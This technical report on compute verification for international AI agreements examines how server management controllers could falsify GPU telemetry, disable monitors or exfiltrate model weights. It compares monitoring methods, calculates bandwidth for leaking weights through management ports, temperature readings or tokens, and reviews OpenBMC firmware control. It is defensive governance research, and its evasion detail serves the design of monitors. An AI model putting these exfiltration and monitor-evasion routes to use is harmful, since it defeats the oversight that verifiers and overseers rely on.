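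A verifier could instead take the readings from the controller, since the host's operating system cannot alter those, but the method would then rely completely on the controller. Collecting the readings by both routes and comparing them is better, because false readings from the controller alone would not match those from the other route. The comparison doesn't protect against a prover who controls both routes, or against false values from the GPU's own firmware.

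*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to monitor GPUs without the readings, since someone with full rights on the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle that it can't prepare for and times the answer, which will be late if the GPU is busy with something else. In one version, the GPU must find an input *x* whose hash *H(x)* is below a target. If each guess succeeds with probability *p*, the GPU needs 1/*p* guesses on average, so the verifier can set the amount of work by choosing the target.

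A controller can't produce correct answers faster than the hardware allows, but it could delay them by lowering the GPU's power limit, and so make an honest prover look dishonest. Monfared and colleagues present the timings as indications of use, not proof.

### Monitoring software on the host

The verifier could also install a program on each server to record which jobs run and what software they use. An ordinary program is only as trustworthy as the operating system it runs on, which some controllers can alter or replace.

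The prover already runs the host and can interfere with the program directly, so the controller would mainly help it hide that interference better. A server maker may have no access except through the controller. If the program collects detailed logs of the prover's work in one place, it also makes them easier to copy for anyone spying through the controller.

### Attestation and confidential computing

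Signed reports can make the verifier less dependent on the host. According to Petrie and Aarne, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on records of how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's design, secret keys in the main processor and the GPU sign a list of the software that was loaded at the start. A temporary key then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who has the full logs can check them against the signatures.

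A controller that carries such a report can't change it without breaking the signature. It can still withhold the report or switch off the server, and the verifier would notice either but might not know who was responsible. NVIDIA's version of confidential computing, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, also blocks other devices from reading the GPU's memory directly.

The protection is weaker against someone who can disturb the hardware. Petrie and Aarne explain that a brief change in voltage at the right moment can make a chip accept firmware with an invalid signature, unless its designers have guarded against this. They describe this as a physical attack, but Chen and Oswald showed that a controller can disturb the voltage too when they extracted a key from a server processor. They didn't try this on a GPU, so it is uncertain whether a controller could undermine a GPU's attestation in the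 same way.

Monfared and colleagues are sceptical of confidential computing in general as a basis for monitoring. They point out that researchers have broken NVIDIA's version at low cost, and that NVIDIA does not claim to stop advanced physical attacks. Attestation also can't show what a server did while it was running other software, so it can support a claim about one job but not a claim that there were no others.

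### FlexHEG: a second monitor beside the GPU

The two sides could add their own monitor instead of relying on parts that the maker designed for other purposes. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which Petrie and Aarne set out in detail, take this approach. A small "guarantee processor" checks an AI chip's work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The processor releases only a signed certificate that the chip has followed the rules, so the model and data stay private. Its design would be public, and the rules could change only with the approval of parties named in advance.

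In the strongest version, called an interlock, all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor's part of the system. The processor can then count the chip's operations and decide which other chips may receive its data. To enforce that decision, it has to encrypt the traffic. Petrie and Aarne consider the computation this takes acceptable, estimating it at roughly 3% of the computing power of an NVIDIA H100. They multiply the chip's NVLink traffic of 900 × 10⁹ bytes per second by about 75 operations per byte, then divide by its 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

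The guarantee processor could be part of the AI chip, a separate component or a replacement for something already in the server. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card especially promising, because data for other servers has to pass through it. They also consider the baseboard management controller, or the module that carries it. That module is easy to swap, already receives power readings and isn't critical to the GPUs' speed. But it is off the main data path, so its readings "may be easier for an attacker to spoof".

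They also suggest, but have not shown by testing, that such a module might be able to read the GPU's memory over PCI Express. This is a reason not to rule out direct access by a controller. If the sides put the monitor in the existing controller without changing who signs its firmware, the server maker would control the monitor.

A separate guarantee processor would still have to share the server with the controller, and the design leaves three problems to solve:

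- **Side links.** The interlock is supposed to be the only way into the AI chip, so it would also have to cover the controller's own links to the GPU.
- **The size of the enclosure.** It could surround one chip, a tray or a whole rack. A sealed tray would contain the controller as well, and the seal would keep out tools but not commands that arrive through the management port.
- **Self-destruction.** Some versions permanently disable the chip if sensors detect tampering, including unusual voltages or temperatures. A hostile controller that can alter the voltage or slow the fans might set off this mechanism on purpose.

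Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready by 2027. They estimated that a version built into the chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in the most advanced AI development, and that adding parts to existing servers would be quicker. An early prototype measures power use at high resolution. But in April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had yet manufactured the full design or tested it against physical attacks.

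### Network taps and later re-computation

Cankaya proposes to leave the servers alone and record what goes in and out. The aim is a system that could be added to existing clusters within weeks or months, without a chip that both sides have to trust. It works in five steps:

1. A network tap on each monitored cable splits the light in the fibre and computes hashes of the passing data.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes. The prover keeps the data, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and sees everything the tap sends.
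3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The prover feeds the data into an isolated set of computers in its own building. At least three groups of machines, trusted respectively by the prover, the verifier and a third party, repeat the original computation.
5. If the machines agree with each other, the verifier learns whether the sample matched the prover's claims and followed the rules.

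Checking a sample is enough because cheating on a useful scale leaves many false records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *n* random checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The taps don't use the servers' controllers, so a compromised controller can't change the hashes. This holds only if every link out of the monitored servers has a tap, including the controllers' own links.

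A controller could still make an honest prover fail the test. The repeated computation must match the original exactly, including rounding. If the controller caused an occasional arithmetic error during training, the records would not match and the verifier would suspect a false claim. A server maker could use this to wreck an agreement that its government disliked. The prover might not find the cause, because the hardware would pass diagnostic tests whenever the controller worked normally.

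The machines that repeat the computation would probably have controllers too. Cankaya offers a good solution, though it was meant for untrusted AI hardware in general. A small trusted device gives the fast machine the inputs but not the prover's claimed result, then compares the results itself. A malicious controller in the fast machine would therefore not have the answer it needed to fake. It would still have access to the prover's data, so the isolation has to include the controller's network port.

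### Independent power meters

A simpler way to avoid the controller is for the verifier to use its own power meter. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and took ten million readings a second. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, other AI work and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a short, quiet phase in which the GPU updates the model's weights.

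The controller's own power readings could not replace this probe. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and the classifier did nearly as well with 256 times fewer readings, but that is still about 39,000 readings a second. NVIDIA's management software reads its most important sensors about seven times a second.

A dishonest controller can't falsify the probe's readings, but it may be able to change how the GPU uses power. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a deliberately slowed GPU as one of four disguises for training. Their original classifier recognised 74–92% of the slowed training runs, compared with 94–100% of ordinary ones. After they trained it on the other three disguises, it recognised all the slowed runs. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed small training updates with permitted work, and an extra rule raised its detection rate from 48–88% to at least 98%. The disguises also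 cut the prover's training speed by 28–69%.

All these results come from a single GPU, an H200 card with its own power cable. The GPUs in a GB200 rack share a tray that draws power from a common metal bar, so a verifier would need to measure somewhere else, and the signals from several GPUs might overlap. Gargiulo and Kulp also expect that someone would have to watch the probes on site.

The prover also has reason to worry about the probe, because researchers have used physical signals to work out the structure and even the weights of neural networks. It would therefore want the meter to report only a verdict, such as "training" or "not training", and the recordings to stay in the building.

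### How the methods compare

| Method | Could a dishonest controller falsify it? | Could it disable it? | Could it leak secrets through it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and temperature from the servers | Yes, it supplies the readings | Yes | Yes, by sending too much detail |
| Classifying work from GPU readings | Yes if the readings come through the controller; otherwise it must take over the host | Yes | Yes, by the same routes |
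| Monitoring software on the host | Yes, if it can take over the host | Yes, by restarting the host | Yes, by copying the logs |
| Attestation and confidential computing | Not the signature; possibly the protected work, by causing errors | Yes, by withholding reports or cutting power | Difficult, but possible on at least one older processor |
| FlexHEG with an interlock | Probably not, if the interlock covers the side links | Yes, by cutting power | Probably not, with the same condition |
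| Network taps and re-computation | Not if every link has a tap, but it could make honest records fail | No, only the servers | Not through the taps; possibly from the machines that re-compute |
| Independent power meters | Not the reading, but it could alter the GPU's power use | No, only the servers | No, though the recordings are sensitive |

The "falsify" column matters most to the verifier and the "leak" column to the prover. Taps and meters do best in both, but they need physical access and guards.

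Combining methods would be stronger than using any one alone. The controller's readings are still useful if the verifier checks them against a meter. If the controller reported an idle GPU while the meter showed training, the mismatch would be good evidence of cheating or a serious fault, and an investigator could then read the controller's flash chip directly.

### What researchers have written about controllers

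Of the 2025 and 2026 works discussed here, only Petrie and Aarne's is known to mention baseboard management controllers. They treat the controller mainly as a place where the monitor could run, and they warn about false readings in one sentence. Ansari's taxonomy, Cankaya's paper and the main texts of the two workload-classification studies do not mention controllers. This is a small sample of a growing field, so others may have examined the problem.

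General principles in these works cover some of it. Cankaya refuses to trust any digital device that the relying side did not make, which excludes nearly every controller. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines its subject broadly enough to include network cards and switches as well as AI chips, and a controller would fit the same definition. But an inspector could not learn from these principles to look for 80 extra computers in a rack.

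The omission also affects plans for stopping a cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and four include checks built into the chips. Where no check gives enough assurance, Koopmanschap and Barten would have the hardware switched off and inspectors confirm that it stays off. The controller keeps running after the server is switched off and can turn it back on, so inspectors would have to disconnect the mains supply rather than rely on the power button. Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort, cutting power to the whole facility, would also stop the controllers unless they had a battery or other backup supply.

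## Can the management network carry data past the monitors?

The management network can carry data past the monitors unless the verifier taps it or closes it off. The newest designs for monitoring a cluster's traffic work only if data has no other way out, and a single controller's port could send out a 70-billion-parameter model in under ten minutes. Tapping the port would expose a transfer of that size. Smaller amounts of data could still leak through the temperatures and voltages that controllers report, because nobody can check those readings by repeating a calculation.

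### A gateway that fingerprints all traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues describe the most detailed design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in April 2026. They would put a gateway at the edge of the data centre, just inside the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic. The gateway is meant to stop a prover from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building, not to stop the work itself.

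Hashing the contents of each message isn't enough for this. Messages also have headers with delivery information, and the sender can choose some of the numbers in them freely. At 1,000 connections a second, one free bit per connection adds up to about 10 MB a day. The gaps between messages can carry information too. The gateway therefore does three jobs:

1. It overwrites the free header fields with random numbers.
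2. It holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
3. It hashes the contents for the verifier.

Each side commits to a number, *a* or *b*, before seeing the other's, and the gateway uses their bitwise XOR, *a* ⊕ *b*. The result is unpredictable if at least one side chose at random, so neither has to trust the other to pick the random numbers. Optical splitters let each side watch what the other's processors send, as in Cankaya's network-tap system.

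For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cluster's cost. Nobody has built the full gateway yet, but the engineering firm Amodo is working on a pilot with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

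### The network missing from the diagram

Cankaya and colleagues state that their whole design assumes the gateway is the only communication path. Cankaya makes a similar assumption for smaller units in the system overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the verifier could draw its boundary around a pod of a few hundred AI chips. The prover must then have no way to communicate with the pod except over a tapped frontend link, which carries users' requests and the model's answers.

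Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* makes "no bypass" a requirement for taps, but its network diagram omits out-of-band management "for simplicity". An inspector who used this diagram to look for cables would not know to look for the controllers' ports.

Those ports clearly fall within the assumption, since they connect the monitored servers to something outside them. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes a management network that joins the compute trays, switch trays, storage and power equipment of a GB200 cluster. Its traffic passes first through its own small switches, then through larger switches that also carry storage and user traffic, where software keeps it separate. The management network is reachable from the customer's own network. A Cisco design for GB300 racks also gives out-of-band management its own network.

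Whether the monitors detect this traffic depends on where they are. In NVIDIA's design, a gateway at the edge of the building would catch it if all of it leaves by the same route. Taps only on a pod's frontend links would miss it. Some operators also give the management network a separate outside line so that engineers can reach the equipment when the main network fails, and traffic on that line would bypass the gateway.

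A management network confined to one building can still connect pods that the verifier wants to keep apart. Some proposals, such as the one in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, would block training by limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. That limit has to cover every link, including the management network.

### Ten minutes instead of three and a half years

A prover might also try to get data past the taps by radio, by sound or through the power cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these routes and concludes that the verifier can tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second, because moving a large model at that rate takes years.

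The time needed to move a model over a link is the model's size divided by the link's speed. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 560 gigabits. At 5 kb/s, moving it takes 560 × 10⁹ / 5,000 = 112 million seconds, or about three and a half years. At 1 Gb/s, it takes 560 seconds.

A management port is 200,000 times as fast as the leak in MIRI's example, though it is much slower than the 400 and 800 Gb/s links that NVIDIA's *data center architecture* lists for an AI server.

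The compute trays of a GB200 rack have 54 such ports, 18 for the main controllers and 36 for the BlueField cards. On the DGX B300, NVIDIA connects the cards' controllers to the management network, and the table is based on the assumption that the operator of a GB200 rack does the same. The larger model in the table is 1 terabyte, the size that Cankaya and colleagues use.

| Route out of the cluster | Speed | 70-billion-parameter model (70 GB) | Larger model (1 TB) |
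|---|---|---|---|
| Leak in MIRI's example | 5 kb/s | 3.5 years | 51 years |
| Data hidden in the AI's answers, worst case | 40 Mb/s | 3.9 hours | 2.3 days |
| One management port | 1 Gb/s | 9 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 54 management ports | 54 Gb/s | 10 seconds | 2.5 minutes |

If the operator connected only the 18 main controllers, the larger model would take about seven and a half minutes.

These rates are the limits of the ports, and a controller may not be able to collect data that fast. At the 1 MB/s of Synacktiv's iLO 4 demonstration, sending the smaller model would take 19 hours, which is still 1,600 times faster than at 5 kb/s. A prover also runs the host's software, so it wouldn't have to rely on the controller to read memory.

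The 40 Mb/s in the table comes from the Oxford paper and does not involve controllers. A verifier repeating a computation has to allow for small rounding differences, and a prover could use that allowance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word fragment the model writes). For 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 Mb/s. Cankaya and colleagues expect exactly reproducible computation to remove most of this capacity. Until then, closing the management ports is necessary but not enough, because data could still leave in the tokens.

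The survey's own defences show how odd it would be to leave a port open. They rest on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which limits the capacity *C* of any channel:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *B* is the bandwidth, *S* the signal power and *N* the noise power. The verifier can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and raise the noise with jammers. Sensors and inspections force a cheater to keep the signal faint. Limiting a 1 GHz band to 1 kb/s requires noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. MIRI estimates that the equipment for a group of eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, at most about 0.5% of the racks' price.

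MIRI wants data to leave only over monitored fibre, which rules out an unmonitored management cable. But its list of conductors that could carry a signal out of the enclosure covers the power cables, the coolant and its pipes, and the metal walls, but not copper network cables. A verifier who relied on that list could put expensive filters on the power supply and leave the controllers connected to the management network.

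### Tap, cut or enclose

The verifier first needs to find all the ports. The compute trays have 54. According to a copy of NVIDIA's reference architecture on manuals.plus, each of the nine switch trays has three management sockets, including one for the controller. That makes 81, not counting the power shelves. (The rack also has 81 controllers, but this is a coincidence, because the HMCs have no sockets of their own.) NVIDIA's *Networking Planning and Design* describes a factory file that lists the network addresses of a rack's trays, switches and power shelves. Inspectors could start with this file, but because it comes from the manufacturer, they would have to compare it with the sockets they can see.

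**Tapping** keeps remote management working. Most controllers' ports use copper, which optical splitters don't work on, so the tap has to read the signal and resend it electronically. That is difficult at the speed of GPU links but routine at 1 Gb/s. Cankaya estimates that one programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 400 Gb/s, several times what all 81 sockets could carry, so capacity isn't a problem either.

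Explaining the traffic afterwards is harder. Controllers usually encrypt their connections, so the prover would have to keep the keys to show later what the hashed data contained. It probably couldn't do this for an iLO's permanent link to HPE's cloud, so such links would have to close. The remote console is also a problem, because video of a server's screen contains far more data than a few sensor readings and would be laborious to reproduce exactly.

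A hash of a short message can also reveal the message's contents. If a message held one reading with 256 possible values, the verifier could hash all 256 and see which hash matched. Cankaya and colleagues found the same weakness in answers sent one token at a time. Their remedy, hashing many messages together, would work for sensor readings too.

Cutting the cables is the easiest option to inspect, but the operator loses remote repairs and the usual way of updating GPU firmware. On boards where the controller can share the host's network port, the controller could also move its traffic there, where the frontend tap would pick it up.

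Enclosing the management network may be the best compromise. The rack manager and the engineers' consoles would be inside the monitored boundary, and no management cable would cross it. The operator could still restart and update servers from a room in the same building, but not from another city. NVIDIA's design also connects the cluster to the building management system for cooling, and that link would need a tap as well, or a limit on what it can carry.

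### Temperatures that nobody can recompute

Operators will probably want some telemetry to leave the boundary, for example so that a head office can see whether the cluster is healthy. A verifier can repeat a computation to check it, but it can't recreate a chip's past temperature. A prover that controls the firmware could therefore encode a message in the last digits of such readings, and the gateway would record it without anyone noticing.

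Cankaya and colleagues leave this to rules about how much unverifiable data may leave, and name GPU temperatures, fan speeds, power figures and precise timestamps as examples. Compliance is easy to check, because the gateway has already hashed everything. They don't say what the limit should be, but it can be worked out. If *n* sensors each report one of *M* plausible values every *T* seconds, the readings can carry at most

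*R* = *n* × log₂(*M*) / *T* bits per second.

NVIDIA lists about 20 temperatures and voltages for the controller on a BlueField card. If each of the 81 controllers in a rack reports 20 readings once a second, the rate that the draft OCP rules require for accelerator cards, then the eight racks that MIRI would enclose as a group send 12,960 readings a second. Each reading could carry 8 bits if it had 256 plausible values.

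| Rule for eight racks | Most that the readings could carry | Time to move a 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| All readings, every second | 104 kb/s | 2 months |
| The same, rounded ten times more coarsely | 61 kb/s | 3.5 months |
| All readings, every minute | 1.7 kb/s | 10 years |
| Coarser and every minute | 1.0 kb/s | 18 years |
| One temperature and one power figure per rack, every minute | 2 b/s | 8,000 years |

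Full telemetry would exceed the leak MIRI tolerates by a factor of about 20. Rounding helps little, because dropping a decimal digit removes only about 3.3 (log₂ 10) of the 8 bits in each reading. Reporting once a minute removes 98% of the capacity, and summarising each rack removes nearly all of the rest.

These figures are upper limits. Real temperatures change smoothly and neighbouring chips warm up together, so random jumps in the readings would look suspicious. The sensor counts are rough, and a main controller may well have more than 20.

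A prover may want to leak something smaller than a model. Cankaya calculates that leaking 0.1% of the text written by a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would take 1.6 to 3.2 Mb/s if the text were efficiently encoded. Such a cluster would contain about 174 groups of eight racks, and their full telemetry could carry 18 Mb/s, enough for at least 0.5% of the text. Under the strictest rule in the table, the whole cluster's readings could carry about 370 b/s. A 20 kB answer would take about seven minutes to leak at that rate, so even this rule doesn't protect against the theft of a short and very valuable result.

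The rule should also fix the order, format and timing of the reports, because varying any of them can carry extra data. Redfish already supports regular reports defined in advance, and DMTF gives power statistics as an example. Logs and support dumps are harder to standardise and can be much larger than sensor readings, so they should stay inside the boundary.

Urgent warnings can't wait for the next report. The rack would have to respond to a coolant leak by itself, and could then send a warning in a fixed format. The prover could fake warnings to send a message, but each would carry very little information. For comparison, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that faked hardware failures among 200,000 GPUs could carry about 1 kilobit a day. The verifier could allow warnings at roughly the normal failure rate and investigate if it received many more.

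## Does open-source firmware such as OpenBMC remove the vendor's control?

Open-source firmware lets outsiders read the code a controller is supposed to run, but whoever holds the signing key still decides what firmware the controller will accept. On most servers sold with OpenBMC, the maker holds that key and can add code that nobody else has read. HPE lets some buyers install their own key, which removes much more of HPE's control than open source alone does, but closed start-up code still runs beneath the buyer's firmware.

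### From a hackathon to NVIDIA's racks

Facebook, now Meta, started the first project called OpenBMC to avoid waiting for a supplier. According to Facebook's *Birth of “OpenBMC”*, a hardware partner was responsible for the controller's software in Wedge, a network switch Facebook was developing, and new requirements kept delaying the work. At a company hackathon, four engineers wrote a minimal replacement in 24 hours. It could accept remote logins, change the fan speed, turn on the main processor and blink some lights. Eight months later Facebook was using a fuller version in its data centres, and it published the code in 2015.

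IBM gave its own code base to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Zemlin (2018) announced the transfer in *OpenBMC Project Community Comes Together at The Linux Foundation* and named Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft among the supporters. Most companies now mean this project when they refer to OpenBMC, though Facebook still has a separate version on GitHub. The Linux Foundation owns the trademarks and web domains, according to IBM (2018). OpenBMC's introduction for developers lists a steering committee with one member each from Google, Meta, IBM, Microsoft, Arm and Intel.

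NVIDIA has no seat on that committee, but it is probably the most important OpenBMC user for AI. *Even NVIDIA Has Jumped Big On The Open-Source OpenBMC Train* (Larabel, 2024) reported that NVIDIA used OpenBMC on its high-end AI servers and BlueField network cards. AMD used it on reference motherboards and Supermicro on some servers. A manual that NVIDIA (2026) updated in May describes the controller software on the GB200's NVLink switch trays as an NVIDIA system built with Yocto, the toolkit used to build OpenBMC. The public OpenBMC code contains start-up instructions for GB200 hardware.

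Other companies use OpenBMC more widely or offer it as an option. IBM ships it on its Power10 and Power11 servers. Google maintains its own additions to it, including some for Nuvoton's chips. In July, Intel (2026) released OpenBMC-based firmware for a server board that it has tested with NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. Dell lets buyers of certain servers choose between iDRAC and Open Server Manager, its version of OpenBMC, and both run on the same chip.

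### How a maker's version differs from the public one

OpenBMC is a set of instructions for building a small Linux system, not a finished program that can be installed on any server. Each instruction file, or recipe, specifies where to get a program's source code and how to compile it. Developers group the recipes into layers for common programs, support for a particular controller chip, and settings for a particular board. A developer names the target machine, and the Yocto build tools compile everything into one image containing the U-Boot bootloader, the Linux kernel and the management programs.

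The board layer is the hard part for outsiders because it has to match the server's wiring. OpenBMC's developers call a new port "a non-trivial undertaking" that is best done with the manufacturer's circuit diagrams. Even on a supported board, the fans may run constantly at full speed because the right settings also depend on the chassis.

A server maker typically takes a snapshot of the public code, adds its own layer, compiles the result and signs it. Intel's release notes list one code for the community's revision and another for Intel's layer. The July 2026 version appears to use the same community revision as the previous release. Intel therefore has to copy in any later fixes it wants, and it lists several, including a newer Linux kernel. Intel also requires a licence key to use the remote screen.

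NVIDIA has made more changes to OpenBMC. At the Open Source Firmware Conference (OSFC), its engineers described faster reporting of power and temperature readings, staged updates and debug tokens, according to the conference's *Adapting OpenBMC for NVIDIA Platforms* (2024). NVIDIA kept many such changes in its own version, so that version drifted away from the public one. OSFC's *NVIDIA's OpenBMC Contributions and the Road Ahead*, the summary of a later talk, describes a shift towards developing such changes in public.

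### Can outsiders read all the source?

OpenBMC's licences do not guarantee access to all the source code of the firmware a vendor ships. Linux and U-Boot use the GPL, which requires a company that distributes them to offer their source. But most of OpenBMC's own management programs use the Apache licence, which lets a company change them and keep the changes secret.

Outsiders can read a good deal of NVIDIA's code. OpenBMC's start-up instructions for the GB200, for example, have the controller reset its USB hubs and check whether an HMC is present. NVIDIA's engineers have also been adding code for reading GPU sensors. But according to the OpenBMC change log, a developer testing one of these additions had to combine it with several others still under review, because the public version alone was not enough at the time.

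NVIDIA's *nsmd* is a program that manages GPUs and other devices from the controller. Its build instructions fetch one file from NVIDIA's internal code server, so outsiders can't follow that step as written, though they may find the same file elsewhere.

Some of the code a maker ships is for parts other than the controller. Intel's image includes about 60 firmware files for different power supplies, which the controller can install. Intel's notes give only version numbers for these files, so someone who had read all of OpenBMC would still know little about the firmware in the server's power supplies.

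Dell advertises "code transparency" as a benefit of OpenBMC, but the public base code doesn't show what Dell added to it. Principled Technologies' *Dell Open Server Manager built on OpenBMC* lists several additions, including one that installs Dell's update packages and another that converts logs into the format Dell's support staff use.

### Does the source produce the shipped firmware?

A maker could publish clean source code and ship something else. Reproducible builds are the remedy. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible Coreboot* defines them as builds in which anyone who compiles the same source should get a bit-for-bit identical file.

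Ordinary compilation often fails this test for innocent reasons. The tools may record the date, the name of the folder or the order in which the computer listed the files. Yocto prevents many of these differences by giving each recipe only the components it needs and restricting which of the builder's own tools it can use. It isn't perfect. The Yocto Project warns that, because of a compiler bug, one optimisation makes the result depend on the folder where the build took place. In 2021 a developer published fingerprints of a minimal Yocto image, with a script so that others could rebuild it, in the mailing-list thread *How could we accelerate deployment of verified reproducible builds?*

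Signatures complicate the comparison, because an outsider can't produce the maker's. The outsider can instead compile the published source and compare the result with the maker's firmware, leaving out the signature. If the two match, the maker's signature is also valid for the outsider's copy, and the maker has signed exactly what its published source compiles to. In a real image, the signatures may be embedded among the code. Dasharo's *Reproducible build verification* describes a tool for comparing two images that were built from the same source but carry different signatures.

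A compiler can secretly insert code into the firmware it builds. The public test of coreboot, which builds each image twice and compares the results, would not detect this because it uses the same compiler both times. Both images would contain the inserted code and still match. Two states that distrusted each other would want to compile with tools from different origins.

No outsider is publicly known to have exactly rebuilt an OpenBMC image that a server maker shipped. Intel at least names the two revisions it used and gives fingerprints of the signed files. But it calculated those fingerprints with SHA-1, an old hash function. Since 2017, researchers have been able to make two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, so a dishonest maker could prepare a harmless image and a hostile one with the same fingerprint.

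Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues (2019) made the approach work for a host's firmware. Their prototype cloud, described in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud*, let customers rebuild the open start-up firmware themselves and then used attestation to show whether a rented server was running it. This check added about a quarter to the roughly three minutes needed to prepare a server. The prototype did not cover the controller, and the researchers noted that even large cloud providers often had to install closed firmware signed by hardware makers.

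### Whose key does the chip accept?

The buyer of a server doesn't necessarily own its firmware, according to *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne, 2018), a paper by three IBM researchers. The paper uses "owner" to mean whoever installed the key that the device uses to check signatures. By that definition, Dell owns the firmware in every Open Server Manager machine. The machine's root of trust accepts only Dell-signed firmware and blocks other versions of OpenBMC, as Principled Technologies explains. The buyer gets open-source code but depends on Dell as much as a buyer of iDRAC does.

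Palmer and colleagues describe how a device could change owners safely. It stores the current owner's key, the previous owner's key, the name of a chosen successor, and whether the previous owner may take the device back. Their example is a handover from the "Republic of Utopia" to the "People's Republic of Utopia", which don't trust each other:

1. The Republic signs an order that names the People's Republic as successor. The device then refuses anyone else.
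2. If the order is reversible, both states control the device for a while.
3. The People's Republic accepts and installs its own key.
4. It erases the Republic's key, after which the Republic can no longer take the device back.

The device could also require several signatures for important commands. But the handover is only as reliable as the code that carries it out, which the first owner supplied.

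The Open Compute Project requires secure boot to allow a complete transfer of ownership, for instance by replacing the supplier's keys with the customer's. A proposal for the same organisation by two NVIDIA engineers, Hillier and Zhang, adds the owner's signature but keeps the vendor's. As with Caliptra, the owner can block the vendor's firmware but usually can't run its own.

Hillier and Zhang also give the vendor an override for repairs. The device issues a random number, the vendor signs it, and the device erases the owner's keys. Without this, an owner who lost the unlocking key could be left with a useless device. But once the keys are erased, the vendor's signature alone is enough to start new firmware. A vendor may let owners disable the override, but doesn't have to. An owner who checks the device's attestation would at least see that the keys were gone.

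HPE goes further than Dell. According to HPE's *OpenBMC*, buyers of some ProLiant servers can build, sign and install their own version of OpenBMC. 9elements' *Canopy BMC* provides ready-made source code for the Gen11 models. During a procedure called Transfer of Ownership, the server receives the buyer's public key, and the buyer then signs each firmware image with the matching private key. The first release, in April 2026, was for early adopters and evaluation.

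HPE tells buyers that they need engineers who can maintain the code, people who can manage signing keys, and a security officer. It also says buyers can easily switch back to iLO, but doesn't say whether this requires the buyer's key. If HPE could switch a server back without that key, the buyer's control would be weaker than it seems.

In an AI agreement, letting the server's owner hold the firmware signing key protects the prover from the server maker. But it creates a new problem for the verifier, because the prover can then sign firmware that reports false readings and install it without exploiting a flaw or getting the maker's help.

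### The closed code underneath

Even HPE's buyers don't control all of the firmware. The build for Gen11 servers combines the open image with a separate "bootblock" for HPE's own controller chip. Canopy (2026), the project's blog, describes the open part in detail, including 67 changes to the Linux kernel and a power-supply driver written from scratch, but the bootblock comes as a prebuilt file. Because the bootblock runs first, it can change what runs after it.

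Servers with ASPEED's chips have the same limitation, because ASPEED keeps the first start-up program and the circuits secret. The OpenPOWER Foundation tried to open this layer too. The Linux Foundation's *OpenPOWER Foundation to showcase LibreBMC* (2022) announced a demonstration of LibreBMC, a fully open-source controller that used an open processor design loaded onto a programmable chip. The programmable chip's maker doesn't know what the chip will be used for, which makes it much harder to hide a backdoor designed for one purpose. But buyers still depend on that maker, and there is no sign of LibreBMC in AI servers.

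### Oxide's much smaller controller

Oxide Computer Company, an American maker of complete server racks, thought the usual controller did too much. Its servers instead use a microcontroller called the STM32H753, according to an Oxide presentation. The chip has about 1 MB of working memory, while an AST2600 can have up to 2 GB.

Oxide calls its controller a service processor. According to Oxide's Bryan Cantrill, it does little more than monitor temperatures, turn the host on and off in the right order and provide a text console. It doesn't have multiple user accounts or run Linux. Existing operating systems didn't meet Oxide's needs for security and robustness, so the company wrote a small open-source one called Hubris (Cantrill, 2021, *Hubris and Humility*).

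Leaving functions out reduces the vendor's power in a way that publishing their source doesn't. Without a remote keyboard, for example, nobody can use one to change the host's start-up settings, and there is less code to inspect. But the service processor can still switch the host off and is connected to a management network. In a post about a new server board, Oxide (2025) described service processors dropping off that network, which left engineers with little idea of what had gone wrong inside them.

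Oxide's *Sovereign cloud without compromise* advertises "open source firmware you can verify". An older Oxide page says the root of trust attests that the software is the version Oxide shipped, so Oxide probably signs it. Oxide doesn't design its own chips, and its rules for the host's boot image allow closed code for AMD's security processor, as long as anyone may redistribute that code.

AI companies showed more interest than Oxide expected, mainly because of the attestation, according to Techstrong TV's *Who wants Oxide Computer and Why?* But the compute servers in Oxide's documentation have one AMD processor each and are not training machines. A service processor for a GB200 tray would also need to handle coolant leaks and GPU firmware. Oxide's design shows that a commercial server can work without a conventional controller, but it doesn't establish that an AI rack can.

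### openUBMC, a Chinese alternative

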